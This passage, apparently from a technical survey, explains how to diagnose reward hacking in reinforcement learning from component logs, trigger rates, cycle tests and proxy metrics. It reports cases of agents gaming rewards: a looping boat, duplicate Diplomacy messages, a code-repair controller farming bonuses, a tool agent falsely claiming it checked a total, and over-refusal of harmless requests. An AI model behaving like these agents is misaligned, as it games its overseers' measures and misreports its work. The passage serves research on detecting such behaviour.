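MacGlashan and colleagues make this comparison part of a general method for debugging agents, which they call value decomposition. They change the network that estimates the return so that it has one output per reward component, and add up the outputs when improving the policy. They also introduce a measure of how much each component affects the agent's decisions. Ideally, the influence of component i in state s would be the distance between two actions:

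Iᵢ*(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

Here π* is the best policy for the full reward and π*₋ᵢ is the best policy for the reward without component i. Finding a new best policy for each component would take a lot of computation, so they use an approximation. For a robot whose actions are continuous quantities such as motor forces, they calculate the direction in which a small change of action would raise Q the fastest, and then do the same for Q without component i:

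Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

The constant λ is a step size. Since Q is a sum, the two gradients differ only by the gradient of wᵢQᵢ, so the influence depends on how steeply the component's value changes with the action. A component with a large but nearly uniform value has little influence, because the agent receives most of that value whatever it does. MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all the influences to compare components.

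They used these tools on two benchmark tasks and found several faults, not all of them in the reward:

- In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward went flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait. Adding a timer to the observations raised the correlation between predicted and actual landing reward over the last 25 steps from 0.52 to nearly 1.
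- The predicted value of crashing was sometimes positive, although the crash component can only be zero or negative. Forcing the sign to be right made the predictions easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned.
- In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still.
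- The position, angle and speed shaping in Lunar Lander kept a large influence throughout training, which the researchers read as a possible overreliance on shaping. Several other components never had much influence at all.

The log of falls and forward progress would look much the same if the robot had failed to explore for some other reason. Knowing that the falling penalty dominates the robot's choices gives the designer something specific to change. Each reward component's influence also varies within an episode. In one run, the forward reward dominated except at two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck and preferred standing to falling.

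A simple version of value decomposition learned worse policies than the standard algorithm. The version that matched or slightly exceeded the standard algorithm was much slower, running 26 training steps per second instead of 174 on the hard walking task. Someone who has only finished rollouts may not have component values, because those values would have to come from the original training.

A diagnoser can estimate some of the component values afterwards. For the landing experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues collected 2,000 trajectories from a fixed policy and trained new networks to predict the discounted landing reward from each step. A diagnoser with component logs could do the same for any component. But the estimates would be weak for actions the policy never takes, and explaining a preference requires the values of both the chosen and rejected actions. Policy A's rollouts, for example,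 contain only a few cases of what happens after it opens the door.

### Removing a term and training again

Component values describe the policy an agent has already learned. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights in the sum does not show what to expect once the agent has optimised its policy for them. The only direct way to find out whether a reward term causes a behaviour is to remove the term, retrain the agent and see whether the behaviour disappears.

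In the invented example, the reward for forward moves supplies 55% of A's return. Subtracting it from the logged returns leaves 1.31 for A, 1.438 for B and 1.477 for C, so A now ranks last. But removing the forward-move reward might not fix the training, because training isn't limited to these three policies. An agent that did nothing but collect the key bonus would still earn far more than any of them, and training without the forward-move reward could produce such an agent.

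Subtraction can also understate the importance of a component that was essential early in training but supplies little of the final return. The key bonus supplies only 10.9% of B's return, so subtracting it changes the total little, but the agent may have learned to fetch the key because of it. Wang and colleagues' DoorKey agents hardly ever succeeded without shaping.

MacGlashan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the walking robot. To check whether the penalty for falling was limiting the robot's progress, they trained agents with the penalty's weight close to zero at first and then raised it gradually to its normal value. Over ten trials, these agents made more forward progress early on than agents trained with the full penalty throughout. This is much better evidence than the influence plot alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with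 it.

The test needs several training runs for each version of the reward, since random variation between runs can be as large as the effect of the change. A probe run, which is a short run made only to see what behaviour a reward produces, uses less compute but may end before the behaviour appears. If A's circling stops when the forward-move reward is removed, that reward caused the circling, but a diagnoser without the official score still has to determine whether the new behaviour is any better for the task.

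### Component statistics as feedback for a language model

The use of component statistics to help a language model diagnose a reward function goes back to Eureka, a system that writes and revises reward code. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection. Each reward function the model writes must return its individual components as well as the total. While an agent trains on the reward, Eureka records the components, task score and episode length at regular checkpoints. It then gives the model these values as text, including the maximum, mean and minimum of each, and prompts it to write an improved reward function.

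Ma and colleagues give a second reason for tracking component values, besides the lack of detail in a single task score. The same reward can work well with one training algorithm or setting and badly with another. Component values show how well the algorithm is optimising each term, which nobody can find out by reading the code. In one of their examples, the model responds by changing a constant in the reward for rotating an object, rescaling the distance reward to between 0 and 1, and adding a penalty for spinning too fast.

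The model's instructions contain simple diagnostic rules. If the success rate stays near zero, the model must rewrite the whole reward function. If a component's values barely change throughout training, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written, and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. If a component is much larger than the others, the model must rescale it.

Policy A shows why the first rule matters. Without a success rate, only the rules about flat and oversized components remain. Following them, the model would correctly shrink the rewards for walking and the key. But the door and far-room components have barely changed since the early checkpoint, so one recommended option is to discard them, which would remove the only terms that reward getting through the door. A flat component may be useless, or it may belong to a stage of the task that the agent has not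 reached yet.

To measure the value of reward reflection, Ma and colleagues gave the model only the task score in some runs, without the component values. The average normalised score over one group of robot tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Both versions had the task score, so this is good evidence only that component values help when the score is also available. In another experiment, which taught a simulated humanoid to run, the task score was replaced by feedback from a person who could see whether the running looked right. A large majority of 20 users preferred the result to the best automatic version, although it ran slightly slower.

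### Learned rewards without named terms

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human preferences to give each response a single score. The score has no named components to log, and an outside investigator may not have access to the reward model. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward and its components by comparing a model's responses before and after reinforcement learning.

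Their method assumes that training made a response more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward. If π₀ is the original model, π_E the trained one, x the prompt and τ the response, then

R(x, τ) = β log[π_E(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)] + a constant for the prompt

where β measures how strongly the training held the model to its original behaviour. In other words, a response has a high reconstructed reward if training made it much more likely. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues take one response from the trained model and four from the original. They then train a network to give the highest score to the response from the trained model. This requires only the ability to sample responses from both models.

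The reconstruction is exact only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores are therefore comparable between responses to the same prompt, but a higher score on one prompt than on another may reflect only a difference in the constants.

To split the reconstructed reward into components, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal activity of another network as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's last layer is linear, so each active feature adds a definite amount to the score. Beigi and colleagues then look for features that are unusually active in responses already known to be hacked. For feature i, let H̄ᵢ be its average contribution to the reward on the hacked responses, and let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of its contribution in general. The hacking index is

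Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / (σᵢ + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method flags a feature if its average contribution is positive and its index is above 2.

The subtraction serves much the same purpose as the covariance share. Suppose a feature for helpfulness contributes 3.0 on the hacked responses and 2.9 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A feature for padding contributes 0.8 on the hacked responses and 0.2 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Helpfulness supplies more of the reward, but its index is only 0.2, compared with 3.0 for padding. The prompt constants could distort this comparison if the hacked responses come from unusual prompts, so ordinary responses to similar prompts would be a sensible baseline.

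Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models that they could query directly. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They state in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but their results do not support this. The two rewards agreed on about nine in ten of the responses in the top tenth, where hacking is most likely. In a separate test, using 5,000 pairs of responses instead of the usual 50,000 lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79.

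The researchers next tested whether the reward from the flagged features could distinguish hacked responses from normal ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Type of hacking | Total proxy reward | Simple heuristic | Flagged features (IR3) |
|---|---|---|---|
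| Artificial over-optimisation of a proxy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Needlessly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

A simple heuristic already does fairly well on long answers, so the much more complicated method gains less there, but it does add an explanation. The 22 features it flagged for long answers fall into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

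The researchers also removed the flagged features from the reconstructed reward and trained the model further on what was left. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 10.8%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 90.8%. Like the experiment with the walking robot, this tests the suspected cause by changing it, and the result supports the claim that the features were partly responsible for the refusals.

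IR3 needs examples of the hacking it is meant to find. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, and acknowledge that this requirement makes the method less useful for hacks that nobody has anticipated. Someone has to label those examples as hacked, using a judgement of response quality that the proxy reward does not contain. The labels therefore provide some of the information that an official score would, even though the method never queries one.

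## How often reward terms pay out, and which events repeat

A reward component can supply a large share of the return because each reward is large or because the agent collects small rewards many times. Policy A gets 41% of its return from the key because it collects its 0.2 reward six times per episode, while policy B collects it once. The contribution ratio combines the size and number of rewards, so the diagnoser has to count the rewards separately to detect A's repetition.

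### Trigger rates

A component triggers at a step if its logged value there is not zero. Let nᵢ(e) be the number of steps in episode e at which component i triggers, and T(e) the number of steps in the episode. The term "trigger rate" can refer to any of the following:

- the rate per step, pᵢ = Σnᵢ(e) / ΣT(e), where both sums cover all the episodes in the sample;
- the rate per episode, qᵢ, which is the share of episodes in which the component triggers at least once;
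- the count per triggered episode, mᵢ, which is the average of nᵢ(e) over the episodes in which the component triggers.

If T̄ is the mean episode length, then pᵢ = qᵢmᵢ / T̄. The averages in the invented example do not determine all these values, so suppose that each policy picks up the key the same number of times in each of its episodes, and that every episode lasts 100 steps under A and 30 under B.

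| Component | A: per step | A: per episode | A: count | B: per step | B: per episode | B: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward moves | 80% | 100% | 80 | 67% | 100% | 20 |
| Key pick-ups | 6% | 100% | 6 | 3.3% | 100% | 1 |
| Door opened | 0.2% | 20% | 1 | 3.2% | 96% | 1 |
| Far room entered | 0.05% | 5% | 1 | 3.2% | 95% | 1 |

The key component triggers in every episode under both policies, so checking only whether it triggers would not reveal a problem with A. It triggers six times per episode under A and once under the other policy. The rate per step understates this difference because A's episodes are longer.

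An average count over all episodes can hide repetition that is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose another agent picks up the key 30 times in one episode out of five and ignores it in the rest. It also averages six pick-ups per 100-step episode, a rate of 6% per step, but its rate per episode is 20% and its count per triggered episode is 30. This pattern might appear when an agent has just begun to discover an exploit.

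The rate per step is still useful because it corrects for episode length. A makes four times as many forward moves as B, but its rate per step is only 1.2 times as high. Most of A's extra forward moves come from its longer episodes, so the diagnoser should ask why A doesn't finish.

Components that vary continuously need different treatment because they trigger at nearly every step, whatever the agent is doing. For example, a reward for getting closer to the door changes with almost every move. Counting its positive and negative values separately, and ignoring very small ones, would at least show whether the agent keeps approaching the door and retreating.

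### Unusual rates

A reward component may never trigger because the agent has never reached the event it rewards, or because the component's code fails to recognise that event. If the log contains no such event, the diagnoser can use a hand-written solution to find out which is the cause, as with weak shaping.

Seeing no triggers in a small sample is weak evidence that a reward component doesn't exist. A's far-room component triggers in 5% of episodes, so a random sample of 20 episodes would miss it about 36% of the time. Even a random sample of 100 episodes has about a 5% chance of missing a component that triggers in 3% of episodes.

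A reward component that triggers at every step may be working as intended, like the survival bonus a walking robot receives until it falls. But if the designer meant to reward a rare event, triggering at every step suggests that the condition in the code is always true. For example, "within ten cells of the door" is true everywhere in a small room. A constant reward like this gives the agent no guidance about where to go, but it does give longer episodes a higher total reward.

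The diagnoser can find a reward component that triggers without its event by comparing triggers with events step by step. Suppose the key component triggers at 40 steps, including all 6 at which the agent picks up the key. Only 15% of the triggers then match a pick-up. The diagnoser should also look for events at which the component fails to trigger. Some programs log the reward one step after the event, so the diagnoser should check for a constant offset before concluding that the reward code is wrong.

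A jump in trigger rate during training usually means the agent has learned something or someone has changed the reward code. If the code version did not change, the diagnoser should read episodes from before and after the jump.

The rate of an unrewarded event can also change before the return does. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs in which a language model learned the board game Diplomacy. The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth batch of games, when one continued to improve and the other levelled off. From the sixth batch, a classifier could distinguish games from the two runs with an AUROC of at least 0.8. The difference arose because only the successful agent had learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game.

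Yan and colleagues detected this through features in a separate language model's internal activity, but counting correct calls to the tool would probably have revealed it too. They compared only one successful and one unsuccessful run, knowing which was which, so the comparison doesn't establish how often an event rate gives an early warning. The unsuccessful agent was also failing to learn, with no sign that it was hacking its reward.

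### Actions and payments in a code-repair task

How often an agent takes an action can differ from how often the reward component for that action triggers. In a student project at Stanford University, a small controller learned to repair Python programs by choosing among eight actions, including editing the code, writing a test, running the tests and terminating. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The students compared several rewards, which all gave 1 for terminating with the visible tests passing. The cost-aware reward subtracted a small amount for computation. The shaped reward instead added eight small bonuses and penalties to encourage careful checking.

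| Measure | Cost-aware reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs, share of actions | 8% | 31% |
| Terminations, share of actions | 19% | 4% |
| Mean episode length | 5.2 steps | 14.5 steps |
| Held-out problems solved | 78% | 0% |

Multiplying the share of actions that were test runs by the episode length gives about 0.4 test runs per episode under the cost-aware reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. This is about an elevenfold increase, although the share itself rose less than fourfold.

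The students concluded that the controller was collecting bonuses instead of finishing. The action counts support this but don't show which bonuses were responsible. Running the tests earned 0.02, but only the first time after an edit. Even if all 4.5 test runs had qualified, they would have earned 0.09, far less than the reward of 1 for a successful repair. Writing tests could earn more. Each new valid test earned 0.05, plus 0.10 if it caught an existing bug, so seven tests that caught bugs would earn 1.05. The trigger rate of each component would show whether the controller collected these larger bonuses. Restricting the test-running bonus did not prevent the failure, and the students did not remove the terms one by one.

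The action counts and the held-out score also come from different episodes. During training, the controller sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities, whereas the evaluation was deterministic. A termination rate of 4% over 14.5 steps means about 0.58 terminations per episode, so the controller was still ending more than half of its training episodes itself. A policy that terminates fairly often when it samples actions may never terminate when it always takes the most probable one.

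Four of the five controllers trained on the shaped reward solved 80% to 90% of a small set of held-out problems around the ninth update, but all five solved none from the 29th update on. After the early peak, the students saw the controllers shift gradually towards repeated testing. Someone tracking test runs per episode would probably have had a warning of the failure, even without the held-out score.

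### Repetition beyond what the task needs

A repeated event pattern is suspicious only if the task does not require the repetition. The diagnoser can read from the task description that the invented task needs one pick-up, one door opening and one entry into the far room, but has to calculate how many forward moves it needs. The diagnoser doesn't know where the marked square is, but can find the shortest route to every cell in the far room. Suppose the longest of these routes takes 28 forward moves.

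Policy A makes at least 52 more forward moves than any solution needs, and 5 more pick-ups. The excess is worth

52 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.04

or 70% of A's return. This is better evidence than the contribution ratio, because it leaves out the walking and the single pick-up that every solution includes. Policies B and C average 20 and 25 forward moves and one pick-up, so neither shows any excess. Policy C usually fails by stopping too early, and a count of repetitions cannot detect that.

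Counting single events can miss a repeated sequence. A's key events might alternate between pick up and put down, from the first pick-up to the sixth. These 11 events contain 10 adjacent pairs but only 2 distinct ones. A successful episode with the events pick up, open door, enter far room and stop has 3 adjacent pairs, all distinct. A low share of distinct pairs is a simple sign of repetition, but the share also tends to fall as episodes get longer, so the diagnoser should compare stretches of similar length.

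If the log includes every forward move, the moves between two key events can make each repetition look different. Leaving out movement solves this but hides an agent that walks in circles. The diagnoser therefore needs separate counts for task events and movements.

Revisited states can reveal circling even when the agent varies its movements. If an episode makes 101 state visits but only 30 of the states are distinct, 71 of the visits are returns. The number of returns depends on what a state includes. An agent that fetches a key from a dead end has to walk back through the same cells, but it now holds the key, so these are new states. They would look like returns in a log that records only the agent's position. If the state included the step number, no state could ever recur.

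In continuous environments, states rarely repeat exactly. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, which rode in wide circles around its starting point, might never have returned to exactly the same position, speed and angle. The diagnoser can divide each quantity into ranges and count two states as equal if they fall into the same ranges. Ranges that are too wide produce false returns, and ranges that are too narrow miss real ones, so it's worth trying several widths.

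### The cycle test

Whether a loop is worth repeating depends on how much reward the agent gets each time round. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_L, and the last state is the same as the first. Let F be the shaping reward for each move, and let b be the sum of all the other rewards around the loop, including any penalties. Without discounting, one trip earns

S + b, where S = F(s₀, s₁) + F(s₁, s₂) + … + F(s_L₋₁, s_L)

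The agent is back where it started, so it can repeat the trip, and k trips earn k(S + b). If the other rewards add up to zero and S is positive, every repetition raises the return. If each step carries a penalty, S must be larger than the total penalty around the loop for repetition to raise the return. In Klassen's row of states, the bonus of 3 outweighed the two step penalties, but with a bonus of 1.5, each trip around the same loop would lower the return by 0.5.

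In the invented task, an agent repeating the key loop gets a reward of 0.2 every two steps, or 10.0 over 100 steps if it starts in front of the key. That is more than five times policy B's return of about 1.84. The diagnoser can work this out from the reward code and one pass around the loop, before any agent has learned to exploit it.

Dividing the reward by the number of steps makes loops of different lengths comparable. The key loop gives 0.1 per step. A circuit of eight forward moves and four turns gives 0.16 in 12 steps, or about 0.013 per step. Both loops give a positive total reward, but the key loop gives 7.5 times as much per step, so the designer should fix it first.

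Discounting reduces the value of later trips but may not remove the incentive to make them. With the timings assumed earlier and γ = 0.95, B has a discounted return of about 0.70, more than A's 0.58. An agent that reaches the key at step 10 and then picks it up every second step until the episode ends gets about 1.22 from the key alone. Heavy discounting therefore makes B better than A, but this tighter loop still returns more than B.

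Undiscounted potential-based shaping always passes the test. Its bonuses around a loop telescope to S = Φ(s_L) − Φ(s₀), which is zero because s_L and s₀ are the same state.

With a discount factor below 1, however, the plain sum can be misleading, as it was for the idle agent in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid. Suppose the potential is −0.2 when the agent isn't holding the key and 0 when it is, and γ = 0.99. Picking up the key gives 0.2 and putting it down gives 0.99 × (−0.2) − 0 = −0.198, so each loop adds 0.002 to the plain sum. Fifty loops would add 0.1, which looks like a small exploit even though the discounted total is the same for every policy. The diagnoser can avoid this false alarm by discounting the bonuses and including the last step of the episode.

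One-time bonuses cause a different kind of false alarm. Opening and closing the door returns the grid to its earlier layout and earns 0.3 the first time, but nothing after that. The reward code records that the bonus has been given, and that record is part of the state. If the log omits it, the diagnoser should add up the rewards from the second time the agent opens and closes the door.

Searching rollouts finds only the loops that an agent has already followed. When the environment is small enough to list every state and move, the diagnoser can search the reward itself for loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. Reversing the sign of every reward gives these loops a negative total, which standard shortest-path algorithms such as Bellman–Ford can detect.

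### Repeated targets and repeated messages

The best-known case of an agent looping to collect reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

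A count of target hits might not have revealed the problem, because a good racer also hits many targets. The diagnoser would need to know which targets the boat hit. A boat in an ordinary race hits targets all along the route, but the circling boat keeps returning to the same three. The cycle test would also work, because after each lap, once the targets have reappeared, the game is in almost the same state with a higher score.

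DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to shaping rewards that were not potential-based and therefore changed the best policy. This explains why circling earned a high reward, but potential-based shaping would not necessarily have taught the boat to race. OpenAI's description doesn't mention a separate reward for finishing. If there was none, potential-based shaping would have given every policy the same discounted total reward from a given start, whether or not the boat finished the course.

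The Diplomacy agents had a much smaller incentive to repeat themselves. Yan and colleagues explain that the reward included 1 for each supply centre gained (a territory that helps determine a player's strength). To encourage negotiation, it also included 0.02 for each message the agent sent during a movement phase. Fifty messages were therefore worth as much as one supply centre. A phase could last 40 turns, so even one message per turn could earn up to 0.8 per phase.

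The training algorithm may have made this incentive stronger than it looks. It compared the returns of 16 games that started under the same conditions and reinforced behaviour from those that scored above the group's average. If games ended with the same supply centres and no other differences in reward, the number of messages alone would determine which ones the algorithm reinforced. The bonus did not depend on what the messages said.

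The agent learned to send duplicate messages. While investigating these, Yan and colleagues were surprised to find that it also wrote duplicate entries in its diary, a note-taking tool that brought no reward. The two behaviours were highly correlated, and a text search for matching patterns confirmed both. The researchers interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that had spread to a similar but unrewarded action. Training may instead have made the agent more repetitive in general. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test most causal relationships. Retraining without the message bonus would help decide between these explanations.

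A component log would not have shown the duplicate diary entries, because no component rewarded them. The diagnoser therefore has to count unrewarded events too, and shouldn't assume that a repeated event is itself rewarded. The duplicates also appeared in the run whose performance improved, so an agent can exploit one component while getting better at the game overall.

Summarizing transcripts is a poor substitute for counting repeated events. Yan and colleagues also used a language model to condense each game from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000 and to look for changes during training. The summaries showed broad strategies, such as alliances against Germany, but largely missed fine-grained habits, such as role-playing as an emperor. A simple search through the full transcript takes little compute and finds every exact duplicate, but it misses messages that repeat the same content in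 different words.

### Repeated tool calls in failed rollouts

Agents also repeat actions when doing so brings no reward. *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes training a language model to use tools in simulated consumer, business and workplace settings, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each rollout. The team found that in failed rollouts, the model often repeated tool calls until it ran out of context (the amount of text it can process) when it should have asked the user for missing information. These repetitions accompanied low reward, so they are evidence of failure rather than reward hacking.

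In some tasks, up to 10% of the tool calls were malformed, for example because they named a nonexistent tool or left out an argument. More than 70% of these errors occurred in failed rollouts, but the strength of that association depends on what share of all calls the failed rollouts made. If they also made that share of the calls, their error rate would be no higher than that of successful rollouts. A rollout that repeats calls until it runs out of context makes many calls, so the diagnoser should compare errors per call as well as total errors.

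The team audited suspicious high-reward rollouts separately. In a shopping task, the model invented prices for items that had none and falsely claimed to have checked the total. In another task, it happened to choose the best supplier without doing the comparison needed to show that the choice was the best. Neither fault has to produce repeated events in the log, so a rollout with a clean repetition count can still contain fabricated evidence.

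*SearchArt* (2026), by the same team, examines repetition in an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Many of its rollouts exceeded the context limit without giving an answer. The team compared the number and share of valid tool calls (those that ran successfully and returned a meaningful result) across groups of rollouts. It concluded that many of the overlong rollouts came from repetitive searches that found little, not from faults in the environment. The team called this over-searching and added a penalty for redundant and unproductive tool calls. It did not simply exclude all overlong rollouts from training, because some of them contained useful work.

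The training reward also includes a term that is highest when the share of permitted turns the agent uses lies between two thresholds, τ₂ and τ₃. The term falls for longer rollouts, which discourages endless searching, and for shorter ones, which discourages hasty answers. But an agent that has found the right answer before τ₂ can increase its reward by making more calls until it reaches τ₂, provided the redundancy penalty is smaller than the gain. Unusually many rollouts that end just after τ₂ would suggest that the agent is doing this.

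### Repetition that serves the task

The number of searches a question needs is hard to specify in advance. SearchArt accepted example trajectories of 3 to 100 turns for its agent to imitate. In such tasks, the diagnoser has to look at what changes between repeated searches.

Running the same tests after each edit is normal, because the code has changed. Sending the same search query twice may be reasonable if the first attempt failed. SearchArt's search and web-page tools relied on online services with variable delays, temporary failures and rate limits, so retrying a failed request could return something new. The system cached search results, so repeating a successful query returned the same results and could help only if the agent had lost them from its context.

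Suppose each call to an unreliable tool independently fails 20% of the time. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1.25 calls on average, and more than three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). Two or three identical calls after errors would be unremarkable, but ten would be very unlikely. However, failures tend to cluster during an outage, so the diagnoser should check whether other rollouts had errors at the same time. An outage would explain the errors, but endless retries still wouldn't be a good strategy, because the agent could wait or try another tool.

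A walking robot repeats its movements throughout a successful episode. Suppose each stride takes 25 timesteps and carries the robot half a metre forward. Its joint angles and speeds return to the same values after each stride, so a log that contains only these would show a loop with a positive reward. The cycle test would wrongly flag this as a possible exploit. If the log also contains the robot's position, the loop disappears, because the position changes with each stride.

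A robot that rocks back and forth on the spot keeps returning to the same position. If it receives a bonus for staying upright, it can collect that bonus on every repetition without making progress. This would be a good reason to suspect reward hacking in a walking task, but the same movement could be correct in a balancing task.

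## Task proxy metrics in place of the official reward

Reward components and event counts are not enough to determine whether the rocking robot is doing its task, so the diagnoser also needs a measure of how well the robot performs it. A task proxy metric is a number that the diagnoser computes from the rollout and uses in place of the official score.

### What makes a proxy useful

A proxy should follow from the task description. In the invented task, the agent must take a key, open a door, enter the far room and stop on a marked square, so the number of these steps it completes is a reasonable proxy. Forward moves are just as easy to count, but the description doesn't mention them.

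A proxy can only be computed from information in the rollout. The share of episodes that end on the marked square would be an ideal proxy, but the log doesn't record the square's position.

The agent shouldn't train on the proxy. If it does, it may learn to raise the proxy score without getting better at the task, and the diagnoser loses an independent check.

The hardest requirement is that the proxy should fail for different reasons than the training reward. Suppose the diagnoser scores each episode by the share of three milestones that the agent reaches: picking up the key, opening the door and entering the far room. If every episode includes at least one pick-up, the average scores are:

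| Policy | Training return | Milestones reached | Official score (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.910 | 42% | 4% |
| B | 1.838 | 97% | 93% |
| C | 1.977 | 99% | 10% |

The proxy exposes A because it counts each event only once, so the agent gains nothing by picking up the key again. It doesn't expose C because neither the proxy nor the training reward measures anything after the agent enters the far room, so both rank C above B.

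### Kinds of proxy and their blind spots

Milestones suit tasks with distinct stages, and they show how far a failed agent got. They miss whatever happens after the last milestone, and they can miss reversals, as when a robot grasps a cube and then drops it. They can also penalise a good solution that the diagnoser didn't foresee, such as opening a door with a shoulder when one of the milestones is "grasp the handle".

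A final-state check tests only where things ended up, so it gives the same result whether the agent pushed a package to its destination or threw it there. In the invented task, the log records where the agent stops. If B usually stops in one cell and C in another, the diagnoser can tell that the two policies end differently, but not which of them ends on the square.

Progress measures, such as distance to a target or forward speed, also distinguish between degrees of failure, but averaging them over an episode can hide what the agent did. For example, a quadcopter that has to hover at a target for 500 steps could stay 0.4 metres away throughout and never reach it. Its average distance would be the same if it spent 50 steps 4 metres away and hovered exactly on target for the other 450.

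Comparing trajectories avoids the need for a numerical scale. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It applies to a reward together with its discount factor, because discounting can change the ranking.

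A person who knew where the square was would rank B above C and C above A. The training return reverses all three pairs, so the coefficient is −1. With the potential-based key bonus and no reward for forward moves, only B and C are in the wrong order, and the coefficient rises to (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. But a person who couldn't see the square might call B and C equally good. The same reward would then look much better, with a coefficient of 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82, because the person knew less.

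A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, can judge videos of rollouts. This helps with qualities that are hard to put into numbers, such as whether a robot moves naturally. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which designs rewards for a racing game, assumes that the search has no access to a fitness function, because success can be too vague or too complex to define numerically. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a vision-language model describes paired clips of the trained agents and a language model picks the better agent in each pair. A Bradley–Terry ranking then combines these choices. It gives each agent a strength s and assumes that agent i beats agent j with probability

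1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

so an agent whose strength is 1 higher should win 73% of comparisons. A person gives feedback on the winner, which means that human judgement still enters the process. A ranking like this always has a winner, even if every agent in it fails the task. Video judgements also miss anything too small or too brief to see in the frames.

### Eureka's fitness function

Eureka needs no proxy because it can query its fitness function F for every candidate reward. In each round, the language model writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward with the highest F value. The model then revises that reward through reward reflection. With five rounds per run and five runs per task, Eureka can query F for up to 400 reward functions on a task.

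Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which involve a pair of robotic hands. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The researchers also used F to measure these results, scoring each training run by its highest F value among ten checkpoints. They scored the human-written rewards the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how well Eureka would work if nobody could supply F.

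Eureka's fitness function, F, is a success flag for the hand tasks and varies across the other nine tasks. In a later release of Eureka, the fitness functions for a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid use the change in a potential, an internal simulator variable that isn't in the agent's observations. Someone with only the observations would need another measure, such as forward speed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want and that many open-ended tasks have no such function.

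### Metrics from the task description

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls try to remove this dependence with a system called LEARN-Opt. A user describes the system and the task objective in ordinary language. LEARN-Opt then works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the names of the state and action variables from the description and writes eight candidate reward functions.
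2. LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each candidate and saves the states and actions from test episodes in a table.
3. A language model works out what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. It then writes code to compute the metric from the table, and more code to rank the candidates by it. Together, these programs form an analyser.
4. LEARN-Opt builds three analysers in this way. Each votes for a candidate, and the majority decides.
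5. The language model revises the winning reward, using its metric values as feedback. The same analysers judge every later round.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five simulated control tasks. They scored the results with metrics they had written by hand, which LEARN-Opt did not use during its search. They also ran a version that selected rewards with those metrics. The table shows scores on random seeds that the search had not used.

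| Task and hand-written metric | Simulator's original reward | Derived metrics: average run | Derived metrics: best run | Hand-written metrics: average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
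| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The best run beat the simulator's original reward on four of the five tasks. But the researchers identified the best run by its score on the hand-written metrics, which someone without the official score could not do. The average run, a fairer guide, did worse than the original reward on every task.

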